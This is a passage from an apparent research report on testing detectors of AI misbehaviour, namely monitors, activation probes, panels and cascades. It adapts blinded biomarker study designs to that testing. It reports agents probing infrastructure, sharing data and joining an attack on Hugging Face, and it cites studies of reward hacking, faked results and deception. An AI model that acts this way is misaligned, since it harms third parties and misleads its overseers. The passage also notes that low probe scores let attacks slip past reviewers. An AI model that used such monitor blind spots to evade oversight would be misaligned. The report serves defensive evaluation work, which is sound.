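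OpenAI ran or considered several detectors after the fact. It says that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, and that its production safeguards would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym output as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, it also found that the reviewer it offers to Codex users would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each episode it tested. OpenAI gives no true-positive or false-positive rates for these claims, and METR's agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

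The claim about production safeguards is the least informative, because every ExploitGym task involves hacking. A detector that flags all of them can't distinguish an agent doing its assigned task from one attacking another company. The claim about the chain-of-thought monitor is more relevant, since it includes a lead time. But OpenAI revised and expanded its monitoring after the incident, when its staff knew what to look for. A fair test would use a monitor that OpenAI had finalized before the incident, and would count its false alarms on ordinary runs.

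The training records suggest that there was concerning behaviour to detect. In one run that contributed to the main model, agents probed infrastructure outside their task more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI measured these trends using reviews it had improved with hindsight, so they show how the behaviour developed, not what a detector running in May would have flagged.

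A proper phase 3 study might treat the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack as cases and count back from each one's first action against Hugging Face. Controls would be harder to choose, because over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began joined it, and agents that never used the board mostly had different tasks. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198, or 22%, account for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. If the controls had different tasks, a detector could do well just by recognising that an agent was stuck. The controls should therefore be agents that had the same unsolved tasks but never joined the attack, and there may be plenty, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents.

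Even then, a detector that caught most of the 700 cases would have passed something closer to one test than to 700 independent ones, because the agents were copies of two models, read the same messages and followed one another's instructions. Simon and colleagues' fourth condition would require a separate incident. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

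Outside researchers could test a black-box monitor on the transcripts if OpenAI shared them. Testing a probe would require the weights of the main model, which OpenAI has encrypted and locked away. METR's team could not query the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. This is a sensible precaution with a model that has broken into another company, but it also prevents researchers from studying the most valuable specimen in the bank. METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. OpenAI could also run outsiders' probes itself without releasing the weights, as suggested earlier for shared test sets.

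## Combining black-box monitors and internal probes

A developer that has stored both transcripts and model weights can run a black-box monitor and a probe on the same episodes to find out whether the two together catch more than either alone. A *panel* is a group of detectors with a fixed rule for combining their results into one score or decision.

A panel of detectors can catch more cases than its best member only if its members miss different ones. Monitors and probes may do so because they have different weaknesses. A monitor reads only the text, so a plausible explanation can mislead it, and it usually can't tell whether "I do not know the answer" is a lie. A probe may be able to tell, but it can be useless when the style or kind of deception is unfamiliar. Two monitors that use the same language model with different prompts would probably share more of their mistakes.

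### Rules for two detectors

Suppose a monitor and a probe each have a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 1%. The developer could flag an episode if either detector flags it, or only if both do. If the detectors' errors are independent, they both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of true cases, so "either flags" catches the other 84%. The table also shows what happens if the two always make the same errors.

| Rule | TPR, independent errors | FPR, independent errors | TPR, identical errors | FPR, identical errors |
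|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 60% | 1% | 60% | 1% |
| Either flags | 84% | 1.99% | 60% | 1% |
| Both flag | 36% | 0.01% | 60% | 1% |

The better rule depends on how many false alarms a developer would accept to catch one more case. In a million episodes with 100 cases, each detector alone catches 60 and raises about 10,000 false alarms. If the detectors' errors are independent, "either flags" catches 24 more cases than one detector and adds about 9,900 false alarms, or about 412 per extra case. "Both flag" catches 24 fewer cases than one detector and removes about 9,900 false alarms. A developer who would accept more than 412 false alarms to catch one more case should therefore choose "either flags", and one who would accept fewer should choose "both flag". In this example, using one detector alone is never the best option.

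Real detectors are unlikely to be fully independent, and even a small overlap in their false alarms greatly raises the FPR of the "both flag" rule. For example, both the monitor and the probe may flag an agent that scans a network for weaknesses at the user's request. If the probe also flags a tenth of the harmless episodes that the monitor flags, the combined FPR is 0.1% instead of 0.01%, and a million episodes produce about 1,000 false alarms instead of 100. The developer has to measure the combined rate by running both detectors on the same harmless episodes and counting how many they both flag, because multiplying the two separate rates assumes independence.

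### Weighted scores

Both rules ignore how strongly each detector reacted. An episode that falls just short of both thresholds goes unflagged, even though two moderately high scores may be better evidence than one very high score. A weighted score keeps this information. If $m$ is the monitor's score and $p$ the probe's, the panel's score is

$$z = b + w_m m + w_p p$$

The developer can fit the constant $b$ and the two weights by logistic regression on labelled examples, as when training a probe, and then choose a threshold for $z$.

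Suppose one monitor score is ten times as common among cases as among controls, and one probe score is five times as common. If the two scores are independent within each group, the combination is 50 times as common among cases. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, about one in 200 episodes with that combination would be a case. But if both detectors react to the same thing, such as the word "password", the combination might be only a little more than ten times as common among cases, and multiplying the two ratios would count the same evidence twice. Fitting the weights together corrects for much of this double counting, because the regression gives less weight to a detector that adds little.

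The developer should fit the weights on examples the probe was not trained on. A probe often separates its own training examples almost perfectly, so a regression on those examples would give the probe too much weight and the monitor too little.

To measure the gain, the developer should compare the panel with its best single member on the same examples and at the same FPR. In the example above, "either flags" has a TPR of 84% at an FPR of 1.99%. Lowering one detector's threshold until its FPR also reached 1.99% might raise its TPR from 60% to 70%, and the panel's gain would then be 14 percentage points instead of 24.

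The size of the gain also depends on how many cases the panel and its best member disagree about. Suppose that, among 100 cases, the panel catches 12 that the best member misses, and the best member catches 4 that the panel misses. The net gain is 8 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 16. A developer that saw only the two TPRs, 68% and 60%, could not calculate that interval.

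### The Gemini cascade

A *cascade* saves money by running a cheap detector on every input and an expensive one only when the cheap one's result is inconclusive. Kramár and colleagues built one to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using two thresholds on a probe's score. The system treats a prompt as harmless if it scores below the lower threshold and as harmful if it scores above the upper one. If the score falls between them, a Gemini model reads the prompt and makes the final classification.

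The probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash do seem to have different weaknesses. The table gives the error rates for each one alone.

| Test prompts | Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attack requests | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests inside very long prompts | Missed | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | Missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Attacks altered with known jailbreaks | Missed | 8.7% | 2.4% |
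| Attacks disguised inside a story | Missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |
| Short, harmless security questions | Flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary short prompts | Flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The probe did better on jailbreaks and very long prompts, and Flash did better on stories and longer conversations. These averages don't show whether the two miss the same prompts within a category. For example, each missed 8.6% of short attacks, and a cascade could catch many of those only if the two missed mostly different attacks.

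Kramár and colleagues used a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack. Flash alone scored 2.04% and the probe alone 2.64%. Passing 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either alone. They also report that a cascade beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The 8% and one-fiftieth figures probably describe different settings. If every prompt cost the same to read, passing on 8% would cost about one-twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, and one-fiftieth would mean passing on about 2%.

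The saving is much more certain than the improvement in accuracy, because the error bars for most settings overlap. Past a certain point, passing more prompts on to Flash made the results worse. If that isn't just noise, the probe was more reliable than Flash on prompts where the probe's score was extreme. Flash also gave better results than the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost.

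A cascade is also weaker than a weighted score in one way, because the language model never reads an attack that the probe scores very low. OpenAI's three-layer system has the same limit, since its reviewer checks only what the probes flag. If the probes caught 90% of cases and the reviewer confirmed 80% of those, the system would catch 72%. An attacker who kept the probe's score low would avoid the reviewer. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

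This cascade detects misuse by users, not deception by the model. It reads only the prompt, which often contains enough information for a language model to settle an uncertain case. But if the uncertain case is a model's denial that it has a hidden goal, the language model reviewing it may have less relevant information than the probe, so passing the case on could make the final decision worse.

### What probes add to a lie detector

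EleutherAI tried combining the two methods on actual lies in the Aletheia's Quest competition. Its black-box detector used a small language model as a judge. In the first stage, the judge answered the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply, and separately rewrote that reply as a list of plain factual claims. In the second, it chose between "honest" and "deceptive" twice, with the options in opposite orders to cancel out any preference for the first option.

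The combined detector added a self-evaluation, in which EleutherAI showed the suspect model its own conversation, presented as someone else's, and asked whether the final reply was accurate and honest. The relative probabilities of "no" and "yes" gave a second score, weighted equally with the judge's.

The team also trained a probe for each model family by taking the average activations when a model lied under an instruction to lie and subtracting the average when it stayed honest under the same instruction. Because both averages involved the same instruction, the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising it. The detector used this probe only when the transcript included tool use and the judge found no factual claim to check. This restriction was sensible because all five linear probes that EleutherAI tested gave honest answers higher scores than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset,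 where a probe with a fixed weight would have made the panel worse.

The combined detector's mean AUROC was 0.945, against 0.926 for the black-box version. The table breaks these scores down by suspect model.

| Suspect model | Iris, black-box | Iris, combined | Notus, black-box | Notus, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 0.976 | 0.987 | 0.923 | 0.905 |
| Qwen | 0.967 | 0.992 | 0.872 | 0.932 |
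| Gemma | 0.956 | 0.983 | 0.859 | 0.871 |

The combination did better in five of the six comparisons, and mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.890. The exception was Nemotron on Notus, where the difference could easily be due to chance with 400 examples. But EleutherAI had developed both versions with feedback from these validation sets, so neither the scores nor the gain is a blinded result.

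It is also unclear how much the probe contributed. The self-evaluation affected every example, while the probe affected only a narrow group, so the self-evaluation may account for most of the gain. In that case, the result would provide little evidence about the value of probes, because the self-evaluation uses the model's output probabilities, not its activations.

A panel can outperform all its members and still not be the best choice. SAIN Groningen overtook EleutherAI on the last day with a fine-tuned model that processed each transcript in a single forward pass. EleutherAI now thinks it could have made better use of probes by running several narrow ones. These might detect whether a reply is terse, whether it is inaccurate, or whether the model changed its mind partway through, and the results could be used to choose which detector examines the transcript next. This more elaborate cascade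 would need to be tested separately.

Other measurements of what probes add are mixed and mostly indirect. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes beat monitors that saw only an agent's actions, but this doesn't show how many sabotage steps the probes caught that the monitors missed. A probe with a slightly higher AUROC might catch almost the same steps, and one with a lower AUROC might catch the few that matter most. They cite several studies in which probes matched or beat black-box monitors, for example at detecting models that lie in response to unsafe requests. They also cite Sheshadri and colleagues (2026), who found no improvement from giving white-box methods to an AI agent that audits other models. That result is probably closer to what a developer needs to know, because such an agent can already question the model and read its answers.

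### Marker panels for ovarian cancer

Cancer researchers have tested panels more strictly, with disappointing results. The standard blood marker for ovarian cancer, a protein called CA-125, misses some tumours. Many teams reported panels that seemed to do better. EDRN's *PLCO Ovarian Phase III Validation Study*, a protocol for testing one of them, cites preliminary data indicating that additional markers could improve on CA-125.

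In *Ovarian cancer biomarker performance in prostate, lung, colorectal, and ovarian cancer screening trial specimens*, Cramer, Bast and colleagues (2011) first ranked 49 markers using blood from 180 women with diagnosed ovarian cancer and 660 controls. At an FPR of 5%, the top five markers had TPRs between 40% and 73%. They then tested 35 markers on blood that the Prostate, Lung, Colorectal, and Ovarian (PLCO) Cancer Screening Trial had stored before any diagnosis. This blood came from 118 women who later developed ovarian cancer and 474 who did not. CA-125 was the best single marker in both sets, and every marker did worse in blood taken more than six months before diagnosis.

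The review *Ovarian cancer screening* reports that CA-125 detected 86% of cancers in PLCO blood samples from the last six months before diagnosis, and HE4, the next best marker, detected 73%. If the two had missed cancers independently, flagging women who tested positive on either marker would have caught about 96%, though with more false alarms. A panel of the best markers therefore looked promising in theory.

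A companion study, *A framework for evaluating biomarkers for early detection* (Zhu, Pinsky and colleagues, 2011), tested five panels of six to eight markers that other researchers had already built. The laboratories did not know which samples came from women who later developed cancer. The main comparison was between 67 women diagnosed within a year of giving blood and 476 matched controls. The best panel had a TPR of 69.2%, an FPR of 3.4% and an AUROC of 0.892, which was comparable to CA-125 alone. The other four did worse than CA-125.

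This may be because the panels' designers had used blood from women who were already ill, so the weights suited advanced disease. Zhu and colleagues recommend using blood taken before diagnosis to discover new panels. But that may not have been the only problem, because a new model they built from all 28 markers using the PLCO samples also failed to improve on CA-125. The markers may mostly have risen in the same women. With only 67 cases, the study could also have missed a gain of a few percentage points.

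Mukama, Fortner and colleagues (2022) found a similar result in a different population. In *Prospective evaluation of 92 serum protein biomarkers for early detection of ovarian cancer*, they used blood from 91 European women, taken up to 18 months before diagnosis, and from 182 controls. CA-125 had an AUROC of 0.77. Adding any of the eight other leading markers did not improve on this, even though HE4 alone reached 0.73. Mai, Wentzensen and Greene (2011) called CA-125 the "best of a bad lot" in *Challenges Related to Developing Serum-based Biomarkers for Early Ovarian Cancer Detection*, an editorial on the 2011 studies.

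Monitors and probes might complement each other better than these proteins do, since they use different information and the Gemini results suggest that they have different weaknesses. However, like the original ovarian panels, most AI panels so far have been chosen and tested on known cases, which for AI are often deliberately produced. If a developer fits a panel's weights to blatant lies by model organisms, the panel may do no better than its monitor alone on subtler deception.

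### Fixing the rule before the pivotal study

Choosing a combination rule is part of developing a detector, just as training the probe is. The developer decides which detectors to include, how to weight them, where to set each threshold and when to ignore a probe, normally by looking at labelled examples. With five detectors, there are 80 rules of the form "flag the episode if at least this many of these detectors flag it". If each detector also has ten possible thresholds, there are about 730,000. A computer can try them all on stored scores, and the best-performing rule will owe some of its success to luck.

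Kramár and colleagues calculated their cascade's results by trying a range of thresholds and plotting the errors on the test data. This can bias the results, because the lowest point on a curve with wide error bars is likely to be partly luck. They varied only one parameter, so they don't consider this a problem, and the bias is probably small. But a new study with thresholds set in advance would be needed to confirm how much the cascade improves on Flash.

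Zhu's study is a good model for how to order the work. The team first ran a blinded test of the five existing panels, following a written plan, so nothing they found later could change its result. They then split the samples, built new panels on one part and tested them on the other. They explored all 28 markers freely only at the end.

A developer should likewise lock its panel before the *pivotal study*, the large blinded test that decides whether the detector is accurate enough to use. It should write in the study plan which single detector the panel has to beat, by how much and at what FPR. It should also save each member's score as well as the panel's, so that it can tell afterwards whether the probe added anything. If the panel fails but one member does unexpectedly well, that member needs a new test unless it was already listed in the plan as a candidate.

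Once the developer fixes the rule for combining scores, the monitors and probes it combines must stay fixed too. If someone rewrites the monitor's prompt and its typical score for harmless episodes rises from 3 to 5, the old weights and threshold will produce many more false alarms. The plan must also cover transcripts that the monitor refuses to rate. Recording each refusal as a 5 out of 10, as Storf's team did, might leave a panel's decision almost entirely to the probe, so the developer should decide in advance whether to accept that, run the monitor again or send the episode to a person.

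## Collecting data first and scoring it blind afterwards

A locked detector still needs a fair set of examples for its pivotal study. In *Pivotal evaluation of the accuracy of a biomarker* (2008), Margaret Pepe and four colleagues proposed a way to get them, called PRoBE (*prospective specimen collection, retrospective blinded evaluation*). Researchers recruit people from the population in which doctors would use the marker, and store a specimen from each person before anyone knows who has the disease. Once they know, they pick cases and controls at random, and a laboratory measures the marker without knowing which specimens came from which group.

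### The four parts of the design

The researchers start by defining the intended use and the outcome. In the breast-biopsy example, the population is women with a suspicious lesion, and the outcome is whether the biopsy finds invasive cancer. Every woman must count as either a case or a control, because leaving out the doubtful ones makes almost any test look better.

The researchers then set the accuracy the marker must reach. In the breast study, they place the threshold so that 98% of invasive cancers test positive, and the marker passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its FPR is within the 75% limit. An interval of 66–78% would fail, even though its midpoint is below 75%. A developer of an agent monitor would more often fix the FPR at a level its reviewers can handle and estimate the TPR.

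The plan must also define the test completely, including how staff handle specimens. In the breast study, staff draw blood before the operation, spin it at 4°C within five hours and store the serum at −80°C. For a detector, the equivalent details are the monitor's prompt, the checkpoint a probe reads, the treatment of very long transcripts and the rule for combining scores.

Only the threshold can be left undecided beforehand. PRoBE's designers advise against using a threshold from a small study or a different setting, and their sample sizes allow researchers to estimate it in the pivotal study itself. Hollinsworth's team also estimated the threshold within their study, but with only 350 honest episodes per agent. A threshold based on thousands of random episodes from real use is much more likely to give the same false positive rate later.

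The last part is the number of cases and controls, which depends on the accuracy the researchers require and the accuracy they expect.

### How the order of events prevents bias

In many biomarker studies, the cases come from a treatment centre and the controls from a blood donation centre. Because of this *selection bias*, a marker can separate the two groups by stress, medication or how their blood was handled, just as a probe can learn to recognise the source of its examples. PRoBE avoids this by taking cases and controls from one cohort and recording them in the same way.

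*Spectrum bias* arises when the cases are unusually severe and the controls unusually healthy. A study that compares blatant sabotage with short, successful tasks has this problem. Random sampling from the cohort includes subtle cases and harmless episodes that look suspicious, in the proportions in which they occur.

*Verification bias* arises when people check the outcomes of flagged examples more often than those of unflagged ones. Suppose 10,000 episodes include 100 cases, and a detector flags 60 of the cases and 99 of the controls, so its TPR is 60% and its FPR is 1%. Reviewers read all 159 flagged episodes but only a tenth of the rest, which contains 4 cases and 980 controls. If the developer calculates the rates from the reviewed episodes alone, the TPR appears to be 94% (60 of 64) and the FPR 9% (99 of 1,079). Under PRoBE, researchers settle everyone's outcome the same way before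 they measure the marker, so the marker result can't affect who gets checked or how a reviewer interprets an unclear case.

To prevent overfitting, PRoBE's designers require all development to finish before the pivotal study. However, they allow a team to split a cohort at random and use one part for development. *Improving the quality of biomarker discovery research* recommends sampling from a PRoBE cohort for discovery too.

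With random sampling, researchers don't choose controls to resemble the cases. Matching would remove obvious differences between the groups, but matched controls no longer represent the people, or episodes, on which the detector will run. Suppose 10% of an agent's episodes are long, and a monitor has a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% on long episodes and 0.5% on short ones. Its overall FPR in use is 0.95%. If 80% of the cases are long and the developer matches the controls on length, 80% of the controls will also be long, and the measured FPR will be 4.1%.

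Matching also prevents a study from measuring how useful the matched feature is. If long episodes are riskier, the developer may want to combine length with the monitor's score, but a study matched on length can't show how well that combination would work. Matching is still right for some questions, such as whether a probe detects anything other than episode length. A developer can run that comparison separately and use random controls to estimate the number of false alarms.

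### A protocol for an agent monitor

The protocol below adapts PRoBE to a coding agent and one kind of misbehaviour, taking an action that the user or developer has forbidden.

1. The developer defines the population, for example every episode that customers start between 1 March and 31 May, and lists any exclusions. It writes down what counts as a forbidden action, the minimum TPR and the FPR at which it will measure it.
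2. It stores every episode from that period, whether or not any monitor raised an alarm, with the records a specimen bank needs.
3. Reviewers decide which episodes are cases, using tool logs, file changes, permissions and the transcript. They don't see the detector's scores.
4. A statistician draws cases and controls at random, replaces their names with codes and shuffles them.
5. The detector team hands over the locked detector. An operator runs it on the coded episodes and gives a copy of the scores to someone outside the company, so that nobody can change them later.
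6. The statistician matches the scores to the outcomes and calculates the planned results before anyone explores the data further.

| Group | What it holds | What it must not see before the final step |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Full transcripts, logs and labelling rules | Any score from the detector |
| Statistician | The outcomes, and the key to the codes | The scores, until the operator has submitted them all |
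| Detector team | The detector and its earlier development data | The study's episodes and outcomes |
| Operator | The locked detector and the coded episodes | The outcomes |

The shuffling in step 4 matters most for monitors that call a commercial language model, because the provider may update the model during the study. If the operator scored all the cases first, the effect of an update could look like a difference between cases and controls. *A Scaled Proteomic Discovery Study for Prostate Cancer Diagnostic Markers*, which follows the PRoBE design, describes similar precautions. Its researchers randomised the sample order in blocks, and nobody who prepared or measured the samples saw the clinical data until all measurements were complete.

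Scoring the data only afterwards means that staff don't have to decide during the study whether to act on an untested detector's alarm. Intervening would change the outcome. If reviewers discover serious harm while determining outcomes, the plan should let them report it immediately to a response team that has no part in the study.

A monitor that is already in use can limit what a developer can learn about a new one. PRoBE's designers give the example of PSA, which is so widely used in the United States that researchers can measure only what a new prostate marker adds to it, not how well the marker would work alone. Similarly, if an existing monitor blocks most forbidden actions, the developer can test a new one only on those that get through, unless blocked attempts also count as cases.

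### How many episodes the study needs

Let $p_0$ be the minimum acceptable TPR and $p_1$ the TPR the developer expects. The study should have at most a 5% chance of passing a detector whose TPR is only $p_0$, and a 90% chance of passing one whose TPR is $p_1$. The approximate number of cases it needs is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 1.282\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

The constants 1.645 and 1.282 are the standard normal values for a one-sided 5% significance level and 90% power. With a minimum TPR of 50% and an expected TPR of 70%, $n$ is about 50.

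| Expected TPR (minimum 50%) | Cases needed | Episodes, if 1 in 100 is a case | Episodes, if 1 in 10,000 is a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 211 | 21,100 | 2.1 million |
| 70% | 50 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 80% | 20 | 2,000 | 200,000 |

The formula slightly underestimates the sample needed. With exactly 50 cases, a detector has to flag at least 32 to pass, and one with a true TPR of 70% would pass about 86% of the time. With 53 cases, it would pass more than 90% of the time. A cohort of 500,000 episodes would contain fewer than 50 cases nearly half the time. To be fairly safe, the developer can collect about 630,000 episodes, or it can keep collecting until it has enough cases.

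The developer may also guess the prevalence badly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave after release. They predicted 1.7 cases of one behaviour, calculator hacking, per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the measured rate was 35.2. A developer that relied on this forecast and wanted 50 cases would have planned for about 2.9 million responses when 142,000 were enough. If the forecast had instead been too high by the same factor, the study would have ended up with two or three cases.

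Cases that share a cause provide less information than independent ones. If they come in groups of ten from the same incident, and the correlation between the detector's results within a group is 0.5, the developer needs 5.5 times as many cases, or 275 instead of 50.

The number of controls determines how accurately the developer can set the threshold. If the target FPR is $f$, the actual FPR at a threshold estimated from $k$ controls varies around $f$ with a standard error of about $\sqrt{f(1-f)/k}$. The table shows how many controls are needed to keep the actual FPR within a fifth of the target 95% of the time.

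| Target FPR | Acceptable range | Controls needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4–6% | 1,800 |
| 1% | 0.8–1.2% | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.08–0.12% | 96,000 |

Errors in the threshold also affect the TPR. Suppose that, near the threshold, raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point raises the TPR by ten. With 1,000 controls and a target false alarm rate of 1%, error in the threshold then contributes about 3 points to the standard error of the TPR. With 9,500 controls it contributes about 1 point, which is small compared with the 6.5 points from having only 50 cases.

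For a target FPR of 1%, the operator would therefore score about 9,550 episodes instead of 500,000, which saves a lot of money if the monitor is an expensive language model. The operator also has little need to label the controls, because 9,500 random episodes would contain only about one case at a prevalence of one in 10,000. Skipping the labels doesn't work when the target FPR is as low as the prevalence, because the few cases among the unlabelled controls would then have a large effect on the threshold.

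The plan can include an early stopping point. If the operator scores 20 of the 50 cases first and the detector flags only 5, the 95% interval for its TPR is roughly 11–47%, which is below the 50% minimum. The developer can then stop and keep the other 30 cases for its next detector.

### Finding the cases in half a million episodes

To pick cases at random, researchers must first determine whether each episode in the cohort is a case. Reading 500,000 episodes at ten minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for 42 people. This is less of a problem for cancer researchers, because people with undetected cancer usually become ill and see a doctor, whereas a successful deception may never be discovered.

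The simplest solution is to study misbehaviour that is common and easy to check. *Wink* (2026) reports that an automated system found problems in 29.2% of about 42,800 coding-agent runs from real use. In 16% of all runs, the agent did not follow its instructions. If the 16% figure is right, about 310 runs would contain 50 such cases. A few people could read all 310 runs, and they would need to, because the published figures come from the detection system itself and aren't an independent standard.

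Software can sometimes label every outcome. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) had agents check orders against delivery records. The agent's visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking orders complete without evidence. A program replayed each episode, looked for these actions, then undid them in the final state to see whether the score fell. In each of three scripted episodes, the agent scored 100% after doing half the work correctly. Undoing the cheating reduced the score to 50% in two of them. In the third, the agent had made honest mistakes, so there was nothing to undo. Labelling this way takes almost no effort, but the labels don't show whether a shortcut was deliberate or the result of confusion.

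Checking only the finished product may miss a lot. *BAITBENCH* (2026) uses machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts that invite cheating. Two language-model judges agreed that 681 runs involved reward hacking, but in 272 of these neither judge considered the exploit directly visible in the submission. Leaving out runs on which the judges disagree probably removes many of the hardest cases and controls.

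Some models also say false things without anyone planting the behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 90 politically sensitive questions that models developed in China are known to answer falsely, and had a Claude model judge the answers. These answers are closer to natural deception than a model organism's are, but they cover a narrow range of subjects.

Results from these settings don't establish how well a monitor detects rare, serious misbehaviour. A monitor that reliably catches an agent ignoring instructions may still miss one that is hiding a goal.

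A developer interested in the rare behaviour can instead read a carefully chosen part of the cohort. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, worked out how to do this for software that finds diseases in medical records. Reviewers read every record the software flags and a random sample of the rest. If they find $a$ cases among the flagged records and $c$ cases in a sample of $m$ out of $N$ unflagged records, the estimated TPR is

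$$\frac{a}{a + c \times N/m}$$

Counting each sampled record as $N/m$ records removes the verification bias. Tang and colleagues illustrate the method on 3,336 breast cancer patients, sampling 125 to 175 unflagged charts for each outcome.

The method works badly when cases are very rare. Suppose a detector flags 5,000 of 500,000 episodes, including 35 of the 50 cases, so its true TPR is 70%. Reviewers read those 5,000 and a random 5,000 of the other 495,000. They have an 86% chance of finding none of the 15 missed cases, in which case they would estimate the TPR at 100%. If they find one, it counts as 99 missed cases, and the estimate falls to 26%. The estimated number of missed cases is correct on average over many such studies, but a single study would be almost useless.

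Reviewers can find more of the missed cases if they use other evidence to identify the riskier episodes. Tang and colleagues use a pilot sample to decide whether to concentrate the review on higher-risk groups. In their simulations, this improved precision when the missed cases were concentrated in certain groups, but helped little when the risk scores were weak. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines grouping with sampling that favours likely errors, for the same reason.

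For an agent, the other evidence could include permission logs, user complaints and a monitor unrelated to the one under study. Suppose this triage puts 45 of the 50 cases into a group of 5,000 episodes, and reviewers read all of those and 5,000 of the rest. This gives them nearly enough cases for the study. But if they find no cases in the second sample, they can only be 95% confident that fewer than about 300 of the 495,000 episodes outside the group (0.06%) are cases. The study would measure the TPR on cases the triage can find, and provide little evidence about the others. If the triage and the detector tend to miss the same things, the study will overestimate the TPR.

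The developer must decide in advance the chance that each episode will be reviewed, and record it. If staff read whatever looked interesting, a statistician has to estimate those chances afterwards. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) explains how to estimate them with logistic regression and then weight each reviewed case by the inverse of its estimated chance of review. The usual versions of this correction assume that the records contain everything that made a case more likely to be reviewed.

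A language model judge is more useful for triage than for settling all 500,000 outcomes. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% would label about 5,045 episodes as cases, of which 45 would be real. People could read those 5,045 episodes in about 840 hours. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula that corrects the overall rate, using a smaller set of examples with trusted labels. But if that set contains 1,000 honest episodes, the judge's FPR is uncertain by about 0.6 percentage points in either direction, which is 60 times the prevalence. Correcting the rate also wouldn't identify which 45 episodes to use as cases.

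The remaining option is to plant examples of the behaviour. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) describes a benchmark of agents that operate a computer through its screen. Harmful actions that arose without an outside attack were too sporadic to collect in large numbers, so the researchers created some, inserted them into otherwise real runs, and checked by hand that the results were plausible.

A developer could add 50 such cases to a real cohort within weeks. The FPR would still be trustworthy, because the controls would be real episodes. The TPR would apply only to the planted kind of misbehaviour, and a detector might recognise the insertion rather than the harm. The developer could check for this by inserting harmless steps into other episodes by the same method, because a detector that recognises insertions would flag those too. Probes are harder to test this way, since the model didn't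 write the inserted text and its activations may not resemble those of a model that chose to misbehave.

Planted cases can also test the reviewers. If the developer slips 50 of them into the review queue and the reviewers find 40, the reviewers probably miss about a fifth of similar real cases. This test is worth doing whichever source of cases the main study uses.

### The nearest AI studies

No AI study from 2025 or 2026 seems to meet all of PRoBE's conditions. Kezendirane comes closest on labelling and planning. A written plan fixed the tests, the criteria and a threshold of 0.5 for each of five studies, and the monitors never received the labels.

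The main set contained 60 episodes by a small Llama model, which tried to cheat in 14. To pass, a monitor had to distinguish those attempts from honest failures that also had inflated scores, with an AUROC of at least 0.70. It also could flag at most 20% of all honest failures. Honest failures are much better controls than successful runs, because a monitor that just reacts to poor work will flag them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama monitor scored 0.64 and failed. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.80, flagged 1 of 35 honest failures and passed.

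Gemini would not have passed under PRoBE's rule, because the 95% interval for its AUROC (0.66 to 0.93) included values below the minimum. It caught 9 of the 14 attempts, and the interval for that TPR was 39–84%. Kezendirane also tested Gemini on the same episodes that the Llama monitors had scored, and new episodes would have given stronger evidence.

Kezendirane's fourth study left the number of cases to chance, and a different agent tried to cheat in only 4 of 288 completed episodes. Only one honest failure had an inflated score, so the planned comparison was between four cases and one control, which Kezendirane rightly calls uninformative. At that rate, 50 cases would have required about 3,600 episodes. The agents' tasks ran in a simulator on a laptop, so continuing until there were enough cases might have been feasible.

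Random cases also don't show how a detector would handle misbehaviour absent from the cohort. Kezendirane scripted 25 episodes of an unfamiliar trick, in which the agent added extra orders to its list and completed them to raise its percentage. Gemini flagged none of them, although most of its explanations mentioned the extra orders. The Llama monitor, using one prompt and the full action log, flagged all 25 and none of 25 honest failures. Its alarms would have been useful, but every explanation it gave wrongly described the agent as removing orders, which would have misled anyone investigating.

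Williams and colleagues have by far the best cohort, about 1.3 million conversations from real use of ChatGPT. They took the opening of each sampled conversation, had a new model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour in 20 categories. They froze the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the production results, though the forecasts included a change they made to their methods after the model's release. Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and measured rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The cohort left out enterprise customers, Codex, the API and conversations with attachments, so it doesn't represent most work by agents.

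This forecasting study can't provide a TPR or an FPR. GPT-5 graders produced both the predicted and the measured rates, so if they always missed some kind of deception, both rates would omit it and the forecast would still look accurate.

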